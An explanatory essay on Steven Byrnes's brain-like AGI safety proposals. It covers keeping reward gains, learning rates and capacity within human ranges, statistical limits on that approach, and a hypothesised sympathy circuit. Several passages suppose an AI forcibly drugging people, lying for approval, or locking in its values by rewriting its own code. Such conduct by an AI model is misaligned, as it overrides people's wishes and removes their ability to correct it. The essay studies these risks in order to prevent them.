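# Keeping the design settings of brain-like AGI within measured human ranges

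## Brain-like AGI and the settings that could be held to human values

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do everything human minds can do. It would use the same kinds of learning and motivation algorithms as the human brain, but could run on any hardware. It need not copy a particular person's brain, simulate individual neurons, or have human drives. Nobody has built one. The idea owes most of its current form to Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts with revisions up to 2026, he asks how people could use such a machine safely and says that no one yet knows. Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent version will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says it could take more or less time.

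One proposal for making brain-like AGI safe is to keep its settings at values found in people. These settings, which engineers call hyperparameters, are numbers that the designer fixes instead of letting the machine learn them.

### Learning from reward

Byrnes writes in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that, for safety purposes, brain-like AGI is more or less an "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning" agent. In reinforcement learning, a learner does something, receives a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to do what scores well, without anyone having to show it the right move. A course text from the Gureckis Lab gives the example of a robot that tidies a room, which a programmer can easily reward for each object it puts away. The rule that turns events into scores is the reward function. "Model-based" means that the learner also learns to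 predict what leads to what, so that it can try out a plan in advance. A child who has touched a hot stove, for example, can foresee the burn and keep away. "Actor-critic" means that one part, the actor, produces candidate actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each will bring. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, the candidates include thoughts as well as movements. When a person considers going to the gym and then the café, the thought with the better estimate stays and guides what the person does.

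The existing system most similar to brain-like AGI is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, though the similarity is not close. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are less similar. They also go through some reinforcement learning, but in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) Byrnes argues that nearly all their competence comes from pretraining. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of human-written text, and it can output whatever it predicts. Byrnes gives a partly invented example in which a model attempts a difficult mathematical proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 1 in 10⁵⁰ with random parameters, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On those figures, pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten. The figures are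 guesses, and Byrnes allows that the balance could shift as developers do more reinforcement learning.

Language models pick up human habits by imitating human text, a stage that a brain-like AGI would not have. It would get its motives from its reward function and its experience. If it saw a man queuing for ice cream, it would learn that queues lead to ice cream, but it would join the queue only if something in its reward function made ice cream worth having. It would also keep learning for as long as it ran. The numbers in its reward function and learning rule would therefore matter more than they do in a language model.

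### The two subsystems

*Two subsystems*, the third post in Byrnes's series, divides the brain into parts that learn within a lifetime from a random start and parts that don't. Byrnes calls the parts that learn this way the Learning Subsystem. It takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and some smaller areas. Its output is useless to the animal at first, but with experience it comes to hold the animal's model of the world, skills and plans. Byrnes thinks that flexible intelligence needs a great deal of this tissue, and points to the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum and accounts for 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

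The remaining tenth or less of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It holds what evolution has wired in. Some of this works without learning. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and directly triggers another that makes them run. The rest includes the innate drives, which together form the reward function. It treats pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Byrnes traces compassion and the sense of justice to the same source. On his account, a squirrel and a person may have similar learning algorithms, and they turn out so differently largely because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards, say, social standing.

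Copying every human drive into an AGI would not settle its goals, because goals also depend on learning. A person may want to get out of debt, but the hypothalamus contains no concept of debt. The goal forms over years, as the person learns about money and associates it with things that their drives already make feel good or bad.

An essay on Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk cites some outside evidence for it. In 2023, Fei Chen's group catalogued the cell types of the mouse brain and found far more than a proportionate share of the variety in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if detailed, species-specific adaptations were concentrated there. The essay describes the theory as promising but its details as far from validated. If the theory is even roughly right, the human reward function has many parts, and a list of how strong each part is would be long.

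The builders of a brain-like AGI would have to supply its Steering Subsystem. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, into which programmers can put whatever they like. He says some drives, probably including curiosity, may be necessary for general intelligence. Others, such as the social instincts, disgust and fear of spiders, are human but unnecessary for it. High-functioning sociopaths, for example, lack some social instincts but can still do science and carry out elaborate plans. Programmers could also add drives that are new to the world, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects developers, left to themselves, to combine the drives needed for intelligence with new ones, because nobody yet knows how the brain implements its social instincts. This is a problem for anyone who wants human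 settings, because a drive's strength can be held to its human value only in a machine that has the drive.

### How much of the brain learns from scratch

Neuroscientists dispute the division on which all this rests. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes finds it hard to say where the field stands, because few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He counts computational modellers such as Randall O'Reilly as probable allies. He lists most evolutionary psychologists as opponents, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex contains evolved modules for particular tasks.

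The neuroscientist Anthony Zador takes the opposing view in a set of lecture slides: "The brain comes mostly prepackaged". He cites a patch of human cortex specialised for faces, and language areas with a stereotyped layout, and argues that animals are not especially good at learning but succeed largely because of innate structure. An article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory applies this view to AI, stating that programs such as the language model GPT-3 lack a genome and the millions of years of evolution that formed it.

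This disagreement is partly less sharp than it looks, because Byrnes does not think the cortex is a blank slate. He thinks the genome supplies the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring plan and the settings, and that a fixed wiring plan alone might bring face recognition to the same spot in most people. But he denies that the cortex contains useful know-how before it has learned any. One of his arguments is about the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection, so the fine wiring is probably random, and downstream neurons must learn before they can use the random mixtures. He also cites Blumberg and Adolph, who concluded in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. But he says most of his confidence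 comes from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts, which is difficult for anyone else to weigh.

The strategy is more likely to work if Byrnes is right that a moderately long list of drives and settings, together with experience, accounts for most of what people are like. If Zador is right, much of human nature lies in detailed inherited wiring throughout the brain, and a machine could match people on every listed drive and setting and still lack that part.

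### The update rule and its settings

The simplest version of learning from reward fits on one line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the learner's current estimate of an option's value, and r is the reward the option just produced. The difference, r − V, is the reward prediction error. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of that error the learner adds to V.

Suppose someone expects a new café to be worth 4 on an enjoyment scale, and the first visit is worth 10. The reward prediction error is 6. A learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 4.6, and a rate of 0.5 raises it to 7. If every later visit is also worth 10, each one multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate, so the slower learner needs seven visits to close half of it and the faster learner needs one. But the faster learner also reacts more to a single bad visit. Once both estimates have settled at 10, one visit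 worth 0 lowers the faster learner's estimate to 5 and the slower learner's only to 9. Which rate is better depends on whether the quality of cafés tends to change lastingly or just varies from day to day.

Brains appear to do something like this. The Asterisk essay reports that the activity of some dopamine neurons closely parallels reward prediction errors, but it also describes about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron in the fruit fly, each serving its own compartment of the fly's centre for associative learning. Byrnes likewise supposes that regions of the human brain may differ innately in their learning rates, which can change with age and, through chemicals called neuromodulators, from moment to moment. "The human learning rate" therefore refers to a set of numbers.

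The reward r also has parts. In a simple model it is a weighted sum, r = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …, where each d measures how far an event satisfies one drive and each g is a reward gain, which sets how strongly that drive contributes to the total. If the café scores 6 for food and 4 for company, and both gains are 1, the reward is 10. If the gain on company doubles, the same visit is worth 14, while a solitary meal is worth no more than before. Over thousands of choices, this difference would make the creature more sociable.

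The last three quantities are the discount factor, the inverse temperature and capacity. The discount factor sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. At 0.9 per day, a reward of 10 due tomorrow counts as 9 today. The inverse temperature sets how consistently the learner picks the option with the highest estimated value. When it is zero, the learner chooses at random, and when it is large, the learner almost always picks that option. Capacity is the size of the learning system, which can be measured in neurons, synapses, stored bits or operations per second.

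These quantities are not independent. In the usual model of choice, a learner whose estimates all start at zero behaves exactly the same whether one doubles all its reward gains or its inverse temperature, so someone who sees only its choices cannot tell which changed. A reward gain therefore means something only relative to the others. This also suggests that inferring settings from behaviour will not be simple.

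### What could be held to human values

A designer writes gains, learning rates and size into the code. How fast the machine thinks compared with a person, and how many copies of it run at once, depend instead on how it is run. The same program can run on one chip or on a million. Byrnes guesses that when brain-like AGI first exists, the world will already have enough chips and electricity for an effective population of hundreds of millions, so limits on the code alone would not limit the number of copies. Life experience, meaning the body, upbringing, company and culture from which the machine learns, is not a number. A developer can arrange only the early part of it, because a machine that keeps learning will eventually learn from the world at large.

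The strategy is to keep as many of these quantities as possible at values found in people. It is attractive because if a machine resembled people in every respect, people could predict its behaviour from what they already know about one another, without first working out in detail how drives and experience produce a character. A weaker form of the limits would keep each quantity within its human range, the interval of values measured in people. A stricter form would keep the machine within the human distribution, which also covers how the quantities occur together. For example, some adults are two metres tall and some weigh 45 kilograms, but hardly any two-metre adult weighs 45 kilograms. Both forms depend on whether anyone can measure the human range of a reward gain or a learning rate well enough to write it down as a limit, and whether an outsider can check that a finished system complies.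 They also depend on whether developers would keep to the limit under competition, since one who ignored it might get a machine that learns faster, knows more or does the work of a larger staff.

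## Byrnes's argument from the human distribution

In section 12.4.4 of his introductory series, Byrnes explains why he doubts that developers will ever be able to predict how a brain-like AGI will behave just by looking at people. The post containing that section is about a machine whose Steering Subsystem would have something like the human social instincts, the innate drives behind compassion, friendship and the wish to be admired. The machine's goals would come from a mixture of drives and experience instead of being programmed directly. Its builders would trust it because they understood that mixture, which sometimes leads people to behave well.

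### Two arguments for safety

Byrnes calls one argument for trusting a brain-like AGI "easy & reliable". Its premise is that the AGI falls within the human distribution in every respect, so whatever is true of people is also true of the AGI. The AGI's builders can use this argument without knowing why kind people turn out kind.

The other argument, which he labels "hard & fraught", doesn't rely on that premise. It needs a theory of how social instincts and life experience combine to form moral intuitions, detailed enough to show which features of the drives and the upbringing have which effects. Designers could then use the theory to predict how a machine unlike any person would behave. The theory starts from drives and experience because Byrnes, as summarized in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), thinks the learned part of an adult brain is too complex to understand directly. He compares the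 theory to a textbook that nobody has written yet.

The easy argument fails if a machine departs from the human distribution in even one way. Suppose a machine had human drives, a human learning rate and a human-sized memory, but had never been a helpless infant. Whether it would become as compassionate as people usually are depends on whether years of relying on others help make people compassionate. Observing people can't easily settle that, because all of them were once helpless infants. The departure might be harmless, but showing that would require a theory of how compassion develops.

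Keeping settings within human ranges is meant to make the easy argument usable. But a machine can differ from people in more than gains, learning rates and capacity, and Byrnes thinks it will almost certainly be far outside the human distribution in at least some respects.

### Why Byrnes expects departures

One reason is life experience. An AGI will probably have no human body and spend its early years outside any human community. Byrnes thinks that raising one in a loving family would probably work, but only if it started with the right social instincts. As evidence that upbringing alone is not enough, he points to people who have been mauled by wolves or chimpanzees they raised at home. He also doubts that a family upbringing is practical, because he estimates that a machine might get through the equivalent of 20 years of experience in a week, and thousands of hours of live conversation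 with people would then take up most of its training time. He suggests that it might learn mainly by watching videos of people, which developers can speed up, but no human has grown up that way.

It is unclear how much the childhood matters. Byrnes starts by assuming that adult circumstances matter more, since grown children who move to a distant city often drop the habits their parents taught them. But people from very different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life, and a machine's early desires might last longer than a person's. It could rewrite its own code to make them permanent, or act on them irreversibly before it had learned better.

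Another reason is that neuroscientists are unlikely to reverse-engineer the social instincts completely. Byrnes has worked on this for years, and the third version of his paper *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) is still subtitled "a sketch". The problem is difficult because an innate circuit somehow responds to the neurons that represent a friend's unhappiness, even though which neurons those are depends on what each person has learned. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes leans towards a workaround for machines, in which the machine would watch people until it had formed its own concepts of their emotions, and programmers would then find those concepts inside it and label them. He says a full model of human emotions and moods would also help, but he does not know how to get one soon.

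Byrnes suggests that researchers can realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social intuitions and behaviour. A machine built from that partial understanding could have a drive that is as strong as a human's but works by a different mechanism and fails in different situations. Its designers would also deliberately leave out some human drives, such as pleasure in an enemy's suffering.

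The machine may also be more intelligent than any person, for example if its designers gave it ten times as many virtual neurons as a human brain could hold. Byrnes does not know whether this would change its motives. He sees no obvious connection between intelligence and good motives among people. The mathematician Emmy Noether was very clever and, as far as he can tell, a good person. He thinks the physicist William Shockley was equally clever, but has nothing good to say about his character. Even if researchers found a firm correlation in people, Byrnes would hesitate to extend it far beyond the people they had measured.

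A cap on capacity would remove the extra neurons, but no cap could supply a human childhood or a brain circuit that nobody understands. A machine could therefore stay within every numerical limit and still be outside the human distribution.

### The earlier case for reasoning from people

Five years before Byrnes's series, David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly made a more hopeful case in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). By "neuromorphic" they meant an AGI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They argued that reasoning from human behaviour is appropriate and even crucial for this design, though for other designs they accepted the usual warning in AI safety against expecting machines to behave like people. According to the summary in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), designers could use what they know of human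 drives to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's training.

The 2017 paper also suggests that a mind may need drives towards social interaction to develop its abilities at all. If so, developers would have to install such drives to make a machine capable, and doing so would also make it somewhat safer. Byrnes's sociopathic scientists count against this, although they lack only some of the social instincts. Their example suggests that a scientist can do without compassion, but it does not show that a child with no interest in other people would learn to talk.

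*AGI Safety Literature Review* also gives the objection that even an exact software copy of a person's brain might behave less morally than the original, because its surroundings and abilities would be different. A machine that only resembles a brain would lack even the safeguards of an exact copy. Jilk and his co-authors answered that people will find it hard to prove anything about any kind of AGI. Jilk extended this answer in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, an entry for an essay prize. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that neuromorphic AGI may be the most dangerous kind, and Jilk replied that Bostrom was writing when researchers still hoped to prove an AI safe. Jilk called his own approach a "devil you know" strategy, arguing that once researchers give up on certainty, a kind of mind that people have long experience with has an advantage.

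His reply is a reason to prefer a human-like machine to an alien one, but it does not show that either is safe. A commenter on the essay objected that small errors sharply reduce safety. A mind could be very close to human and still belong in a psychiatric hospital, and as software it could produce paranoid theories millions of times faster than a person. Human institutions cope with such people because most of their colleagues are sane and can stop them, but no one could stop a machine that resembled these people and had power over everyone else.

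In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), Herd still endorses much of the 2017 paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions", which he had only half endorsed at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors. In a comment below the post, he adds that he no longer thinks the framing is adequate for aligning AGI, even fairly human-like AGI. He thinks such an AGI would probably lack human social instincts because they are so hard to reverse-engineer. He also argues that people are not reliably good outside the society that keeps them in check, and that an AGI would not live under the same checks. In his account, genocide and slavery required not only a few psychopaths or some false beliefs, but also ordinary people who doubted what they were told and went along with it because they feared for their families.

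Herd's point about society threatens the easy argument even if that argument's premise is true. A machine that was human in every respect would do what a person would do in its place, but no person has ever been able to copy themselves or outthink everyone they dealt with. Byrnes debates a version of this worry with himself in his *Notes*, asking whether people are honest only because they might get caught. He concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but not automatically.

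In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who creates human beings 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes. She gives them a liking for sweet food, sex and new places, tests them in the Africa of the time, and finds that they behave as she hoped. When she returns in 2025, they have the same drives but use birth control, take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and explore the landscapes of video games. Byrnes tells the story to suggest that designers of an AGI will be surprised too. The story also bears on whether to keep an AGI's settings within human ranges, because everyone in it has human settings. New knowledge and technology were enough to make them behave differently from how they had in Ev's tests.

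### Separate ranges and the human distribution

Engineers would find it easiest to write the limits as a list of minimum and maximum values for each quantity. Such a list differs from the human distribution because it can exclude most real people and allow combinations of values that hardly anyone has.

Suppose the list covers 20 statistically independent traits and sets limits for each that include the middle 95% of people. A randomly chosen person has a 0.95 chance of being within the limits on any one trait, so the chance of being within them on all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Nearly two-thirds of people would therefore fall outside the limits on at least one trait. With 100 traits, fewer than 1% of people would be within all the limits.

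Wider ranges would let more people pass. For 95% of people to pass on all 20 traits, each range would have to cover about 99.7% of human values. If the traits follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the limits would move from about two standard deviations either side of the average to about three. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) But wider ranges would also admit more combinations of trait values that people rarely or never have.

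Two traits are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose attraction to new things and fear of the unfamiliar have a correlation of −0.8 in people. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse linear relation and 0 would be no linear relation, so at −0.8 people high on one trait are usually low on the other. A designer sets both traits at 1.9 standard deviations above the human average. About one person in 35 scores higher than that on each trait, so both values are inside the central 95%.

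The sum of the two scores shows how unusual the combination is. In people, a high score on one trait usually goes with a low score on the other, so the total stays close to average. Each trait has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1 on this scale. With a correlation of −0.8, the variance of the total is 1 + 1 + 2 × (−0.8) = 0.4, so its standard deviation is √0.4, or about 0.63. The machine's total is 1.9 + 1.9 = 3.8, about six standard deviations above the human average.

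Statisticians measure oddness of this kind with the squared Mahalanobis distance, which says how far a case is from the average once one allows for the correlations. For two traits with scores x and y, in standard deviations from the average, and correlation ρ, it is:

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

With both scores at 1.9 and a correlation of −0.8, the numerator is 3.61 + 5.776 + 3.61 = 12.996 and the denominator is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so D² is 36.1, the square of the six standard deviations just found. If the traits follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-trait version of the bell curve, the share of people at least this far from the average is e^(−D²/2), which here is e^(−18.05), or about one person in 70 million. If the traits were uncorrelated, D² would be 7.22, and about one person in 37 would be at least this unusual.

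The one-in-70-million figure includes people who are odd in any direction. Only about one in a billion would have a total as high as the machine's. Real traits rarely follow the bell curve so far from the average, so these figures are only illustrative. But even if such people were a thousand times more common, a study of a thousand volunteers would probably not include one. Psychologists would know how people behave at +1.9 on each trait separately, but have no record of how anyone behaves at +1.9 on both.

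A limit based on the human distribution would catch this machine, but setting it would require far more data. Twenty traits have 190 pairs, each with its own correlation, and researchers can only find a correlation by measuring both traits in the same people. Even these correlations may not be enough, because three traits can depend on one another in ways that don't show up in any pair.

Rarity alone does not make a combination of traits dangerous. A machine set to the human average on all 20 traits would have a squared distance of zero, the best possible score, though hardly anyone is so average. If the traits were independent, only about one person in 220 million would be within half a standard deviation of the average on every one. But a forecast of that machine's behaviour could draw on people slightly above and slightly below it in each trait. A forecast for the machine with two traits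 at +1.9 has to extrapolate beyond nearly everyone researchers have measured.

### How much a partial likeness is worth

Byrnes thinks that knowledge of people can still be useful once a machine leaves the human distribution. In his *Notes* he writes that following human templates lets designers draw on human experience when they try to foresee failures. For example, people who crave approval sometimes lie to get it, so a designer who gives a machine that craving knows to look for lying. Herd similarly points out that people pursue goals, deceive and can be dangerous in proportion to their abilities, and he hopes that thinking of AI as human-like will make the public more alert to the risk.

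Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a more reassuring view in a December 2025 talk on how human-like safe AI motives need to be. He was discussing AI built with current machine learning methods, not brain-like AGI. He argued that an AI with alien motives will behave strangely in some situations, but not necessarily in the ones that matter, and that the strangeness need not take the form of seizing power. Similarly, someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that an image classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. By the same reasoning, a brain-like AGI that grew up on videos might have odd ideas about smells and still keep its promises.

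That is possible, but someone has to know which differences affect promise-keeping. Human variety gives some evidence. People born blind grow up with ordinary morals, so morals presumably don't depend on sight. But nobody has grown up without a body, without parents and at a thousand times the normal pace all at once, and evidence about each difference separately does not show their combined effect. A partial likeness to humans is therefore more useful for suggesting dangers than for ruling them out. Human vices are worth checking for in the machine, but it may not share human virtues, because those may depend on something it lacks.

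### Filling the gap with simulated agents

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a hybrid of the easy and hard arguments. Researchers can't raise children with altered drives to see what happens, but they could raise simulated agents, vary the parameters of the agents' Steering Subsystems and record the resulting behaviour. They might then be able to tune the parameters until behaviour outside the human distribution was rare enough, or they might find that they had too few parameters to do so.

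The proposal would provide evidence where human data are lacking, since researchers could run agents with both of the example's traits at +1.9 and observe them. They could also test the method, because agents with human settings and a roughly human upbringing ought to behave like people. If the agents didn't, the simulation would be missing something important. Outside the human range, researchers would have nothing to compare the agents with, so they would have to assume that a simulation that was accurate for people was also accurate there.

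The experiment could require too many runs. Twenty settings, each tried at only three strengths, make 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Testing a sample of these would be enough if the settings mostly had separate effects, but the experiment would have to find out whether they do. The agents' complexity is a worse problem. An agent simple enough to run by the million would probably never form an idea like debt or justice, so researchers could learn little about moral intuitions from its behaviour. An agent that could form such ideas would already be something like a brain-like AGI, and its makers would need a reason to think it safe before they ran it.

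Byrnes supports testing in a closed environment but doubts that it can give high confidence. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he argues that an AI able to run a company must keep working out new things in new fields, and nobody can include those in a test beforehand. Similarly, he says, he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can look into at least one human mind, yet he is still radically uncertain what humanity will be like in the future. Simulated agents could show which settings lead to trouble early, but they would be less informative about a machine that had spent years inventing options that no simulation contained.

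### Endorsing the process

If it is so hard to predict what an AI will come to want, people could give it social and moral drives they are happy with, let it learn and reflect, and accept the result. Byrnes calls this a "cop-out option". He points out that people already do this with the next generation. Nobody knows what it will choose, but most people are content to leave the future to it. Jilk similarly writes that people can no more know the goals of a human-like AGI than the goals their children will have as adults.

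In his *Notes*, Byrnes adds that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and if people can't, the outlook is bad anyway. Much depends on how human-like is sufficient. People trust the next generation partly because it will have the same kind of brain and body and grow up among them, and because many earlier generations turned out tolerably. That trust rests on the easy argument, so extending it to a machine with a different childhood and only part of the human circuitry requires another reason.

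Children also take over from their parents gradually. One reader objected to Byrnes that handing the future to the next generation has been acceptable only because no generation could do anything irreversible, so later ones could correct its mistakes. An AGI, the reader argued, might fix its values permanently. Byrnes agreed that one failure in a single all-powerful AGI could ruin everything, but he doubts that anyone can avoid creating one. He thinks the odds of a good outcome might be better with a machine than with people, because programmers could, for example, turn down its drive for status, which no one can do to a child. The odds might also be worse, because people are at least familiar. He defends the plan only as possibly the least bad one available.

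## How strong a machine's sympathy should be

Sympathy is a useful test of whether designers could keep a reward gain at its human value, because Byrnes has proposed a brain mechanism for sympathy and argued about how strong it should be in a machine. He makes the argument in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he asks what might go wrong if programmers gave a brain-like AGI modified versions of human social drives.

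### Four drives from one circuit

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts a large part of human social motivation into four drives. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when a friend seems to suffer. Approval Reward is the same reaction when the friend is thinking about them, so it makes people want their friends to like and admire them. Both reactions reverse towards an enemy. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights.

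Byrnes traces all four to a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he described in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The circuit starts with innate detectors that respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person. When one of them fires, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, so any feeling the cortex represents in that fraction of a second probably belongs to the other person. If Zoe looks stressed, for example, seeing her brings up the concept of stress. Brain cells that learned to recognise pleasure and displeasure from the observer's own feelings then turn this into a signal the Steering Subsystem can use. The sign of the resulting reward depends on whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy, and its size depends on bodily arousal.

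Leaving out a good deal, the last step amounts to a product:

r = g × a × f × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, with negative values for suffering. The friend-or-enemy parameter f runs from +1 to −1, a is arousal, and g is the reward gain. Suppose g is 1 and someone seems to be suffering, with p at −6. If that person is a friendly neighbour who causes an arousal of 0.5, the reward is −3. If it is a friendly boss, every meeting feels important, so arousal is 1 and the reward is −6. If it is an enemy who causes the same arousal as the boss, the reward is +6.

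Approval Reward needs no additional circuit. Someone who makes eye contact or says "hey" strongly triggers the other person's detectors, and is nearly always thinking about that person at the time. The circuit can also fire when nobody is there, because the brain generalises from people who are present to people who are only being thought about. For example, someone who realises an hour late that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased at once.

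If Byrnes is right, a designer who copied this circuit could not adjust sympathy and the desire for approval separately by changing the gain g, because doubling g would double both. He attributes differences between people to what triggers the circuit. In his account, a person who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will come to want admiration more than other people's happiness. To build a compassionate machine that cared little about approval, the designer would have to change the triggers as well as the gain.

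### The evidence for the circuit

Byrnes says the circuit is a hypothesis. He considers his general division of the brain "rock-solid" but describes his account of the specific social circuits as much newer, more speculative and "oversimplified at best". He supports the circuit mostly by arguing that it fits what he knows of evolution, brain wiring and everyday life.

Byrnes also cites two studies of rats. Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats helped other rats by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze. In 2014, Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. The second result fits a friend-or-enemy parameter quite well. Byrnes concedes that both results could be explained without his circuit, because rats might find the squeaks of a happy rat rewarding. He had found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to hurt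 rats they hate.

Nobody has found the neurons that would encode friend and enemy. Byrnes guesses that they are two small groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says his hypotheses still need much more work, especially experimental data.

### Between too little and too much

Sympathy alone favours whatever makes people feel good, whether or not they want it. Byrnes thinks it slightly inclines people to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, and that it once helped to justify lobotomies. Most people don't drug their friends because Approval Reward, which is stronger in them, makes them take pride in respecting others' wishes. A powerful machine with sympathy and nothing to oppose it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with something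 that feels more pleasure.

Adding Approval Reward might not be enough. In the *Notes*, Byrnes argues both sides of this question, as a pessimist and as an optimist. The pessimist fears that a machine with both drives would respect social norms while slowly changing them, until people accepted the heroin drips. The optimist replies that a machine able to plan that far ahead would notice what it was doing and, if it valued the norms, object to the plan.

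The optimist argues that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would make the machine maximise pleasure ruthlessly, and an extremely weak one would have no effect. Some range of strengths in between should therefore let sympathy do something important without overriding every other motive. The pessimist accepts this argument, though not as airtight, and replies that it is little help to anyone who doesn't know the right setting. Byrnes leaves that question open. He concludes that the problem might go unsolved in practice but is not unsolvable in principle, as he had once feared.

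There may be no usable middle between the two extremes. If small advantages accumulate, a slight increase in sympathy could tip the outcome from one extreme to the other, with hardly any setting that keeps the two in balance. A level of sympathy that looks moderate over a year might decide everything over a century, which is roughly what the pessimist fears.

Even if the interval exists, the argument does not establish its ends or a unit for measuring them. A gain has meaning only relative to other gains, so one could measure the strength of a person's sympathy by how much pain they would accept to spare a friend a given amount of pain. A machine without a body may have nothing like pain, so it would be unclear how to apply the human figure to it.

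The human range would also be a poor substitute for the missing limits, because it seems to extend down to almost no sympathy. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes suggests that sociopaths have unusually low arousal. Since arousal multiplies the circuit's output, all four social drives would be very weak in them, while hunger and most other drives would keep their normal strength. A machine could therefore be within the human range and still have as little sympathy as a sociopath, which is what the designers were trying to avoid.

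People with very strong sympathy do not necessarily help more. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and people can end that unpleasantness by helping, by looking away, or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine or deserves it. In a comment on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes compares this to a park visitor who may pick up one piece of litter but will walk away from a dumpster's worth. He expects that the more overwhelming the feeling is, the more tempting it becomes to shut the other person out. A designer who strengthened a machine's sympathy to make it kinder might therefore make it better at ignoring suffering.

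### The same sympathy with more power

The useful interval can move when the machine becomes more powerful, as a simple calculation with invented figures shows. A typical human value may therefore fall outside it, even though most people are neither indifferent nor fanatical about pleasure.

Suppose a machine with sympathy gain g could drug an unhappy woman into contentment against her will. This would raise her pleasure by 10 units, but the disapproval the machine imagines would reduce its reward by 40 units. It drugs her if 10g is more than 40, so g must stay below 4. Suppose the machine could also do a willing person a favour that would give them 5 units of pleasure, but the time and effort would reduce its reward by 1 unit. It does the favour only if 5g is more than 1, so g must be above 0.2. If the human value is 1, it is well inside the useful range of 0.2 to 4.

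Now suppose the machine invents a drug that raises pleasure by 1,000 units. The imagined disapproval still subtracts only 40, so the upper end of the interval falls to 0.04, and the human value is 25 times too high. The interval has also disappeared, because a gain below 0.04 is too weak to make the machine do anyone a favour. If its new powers also make favours a hundred times easier, the lower end falls to 0.002 and the interval reappears, but the human value is still far above it.

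A designer could try to prevent this by capping the machine's sympathy. If the machine never counted one person's pleasure as more than 10 units, the upper end would stay at 4 however much pleasure the drug could produce. Human sympathy probably levels off too, since neurons can fire only so fast. A commenter on *Social drives 1* notes that people's compassion does not grow with the number of victims. But copying the human gain would then not be enough, because the designer would need the whole curve that relates perceived pleasure to reward, including its shape at levels of pleasure that no human has ever felt or seen.

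### Editing the human drives

Byrnes does not want to copy human social drives exactly. He thinks Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward "can and should be omitted", and he would also rather leave out teenage angst and bloodlust. The simplest way to remove spite would be to keep the friend-or-enemy parameter always positive. Byrnes has also raised the possibility of turning compassion up, perhaps beyond that of any human. He currently favours a "disagreeable nerd" machine that works out how the world could survive superintelligence and tells people what it finds, and he hopes it would have a superhuman devotion to the truth.

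Giving a machine more compassion than any human has, or no spite at all, conflicts with the strategy of keeping its settings within human ranges. The first change is outside the human range by definition. The second is a less obvious departure, since some people may have very little spite. But if one circuit produces both sympathy and spite, there may be no one who has strong sympathy and cannot regard anybody as an enemy. The machine could then have a human level of each drive, but in a combination never seen in a person. Byrnes's easy argument for safety would not apply to a machine with either change.

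Staying close to human templates makes failures easier to foresee, and it might also win public support. Byrnes thinks the public would probably be comfortable with a machine whose temperament was roughly human, if rather nerdy. But evolution did not optimize people for safety, and Byrnes says it would be quite surprising if the best plan for aligning AGI were to copy biology.

Carlsmith is less committed to using humans as a template for AI. He admits in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that his argument does not answer the worry that machines could find a harmful course of action compatible with their principles. Byrnes's pessimist has a similar fear.

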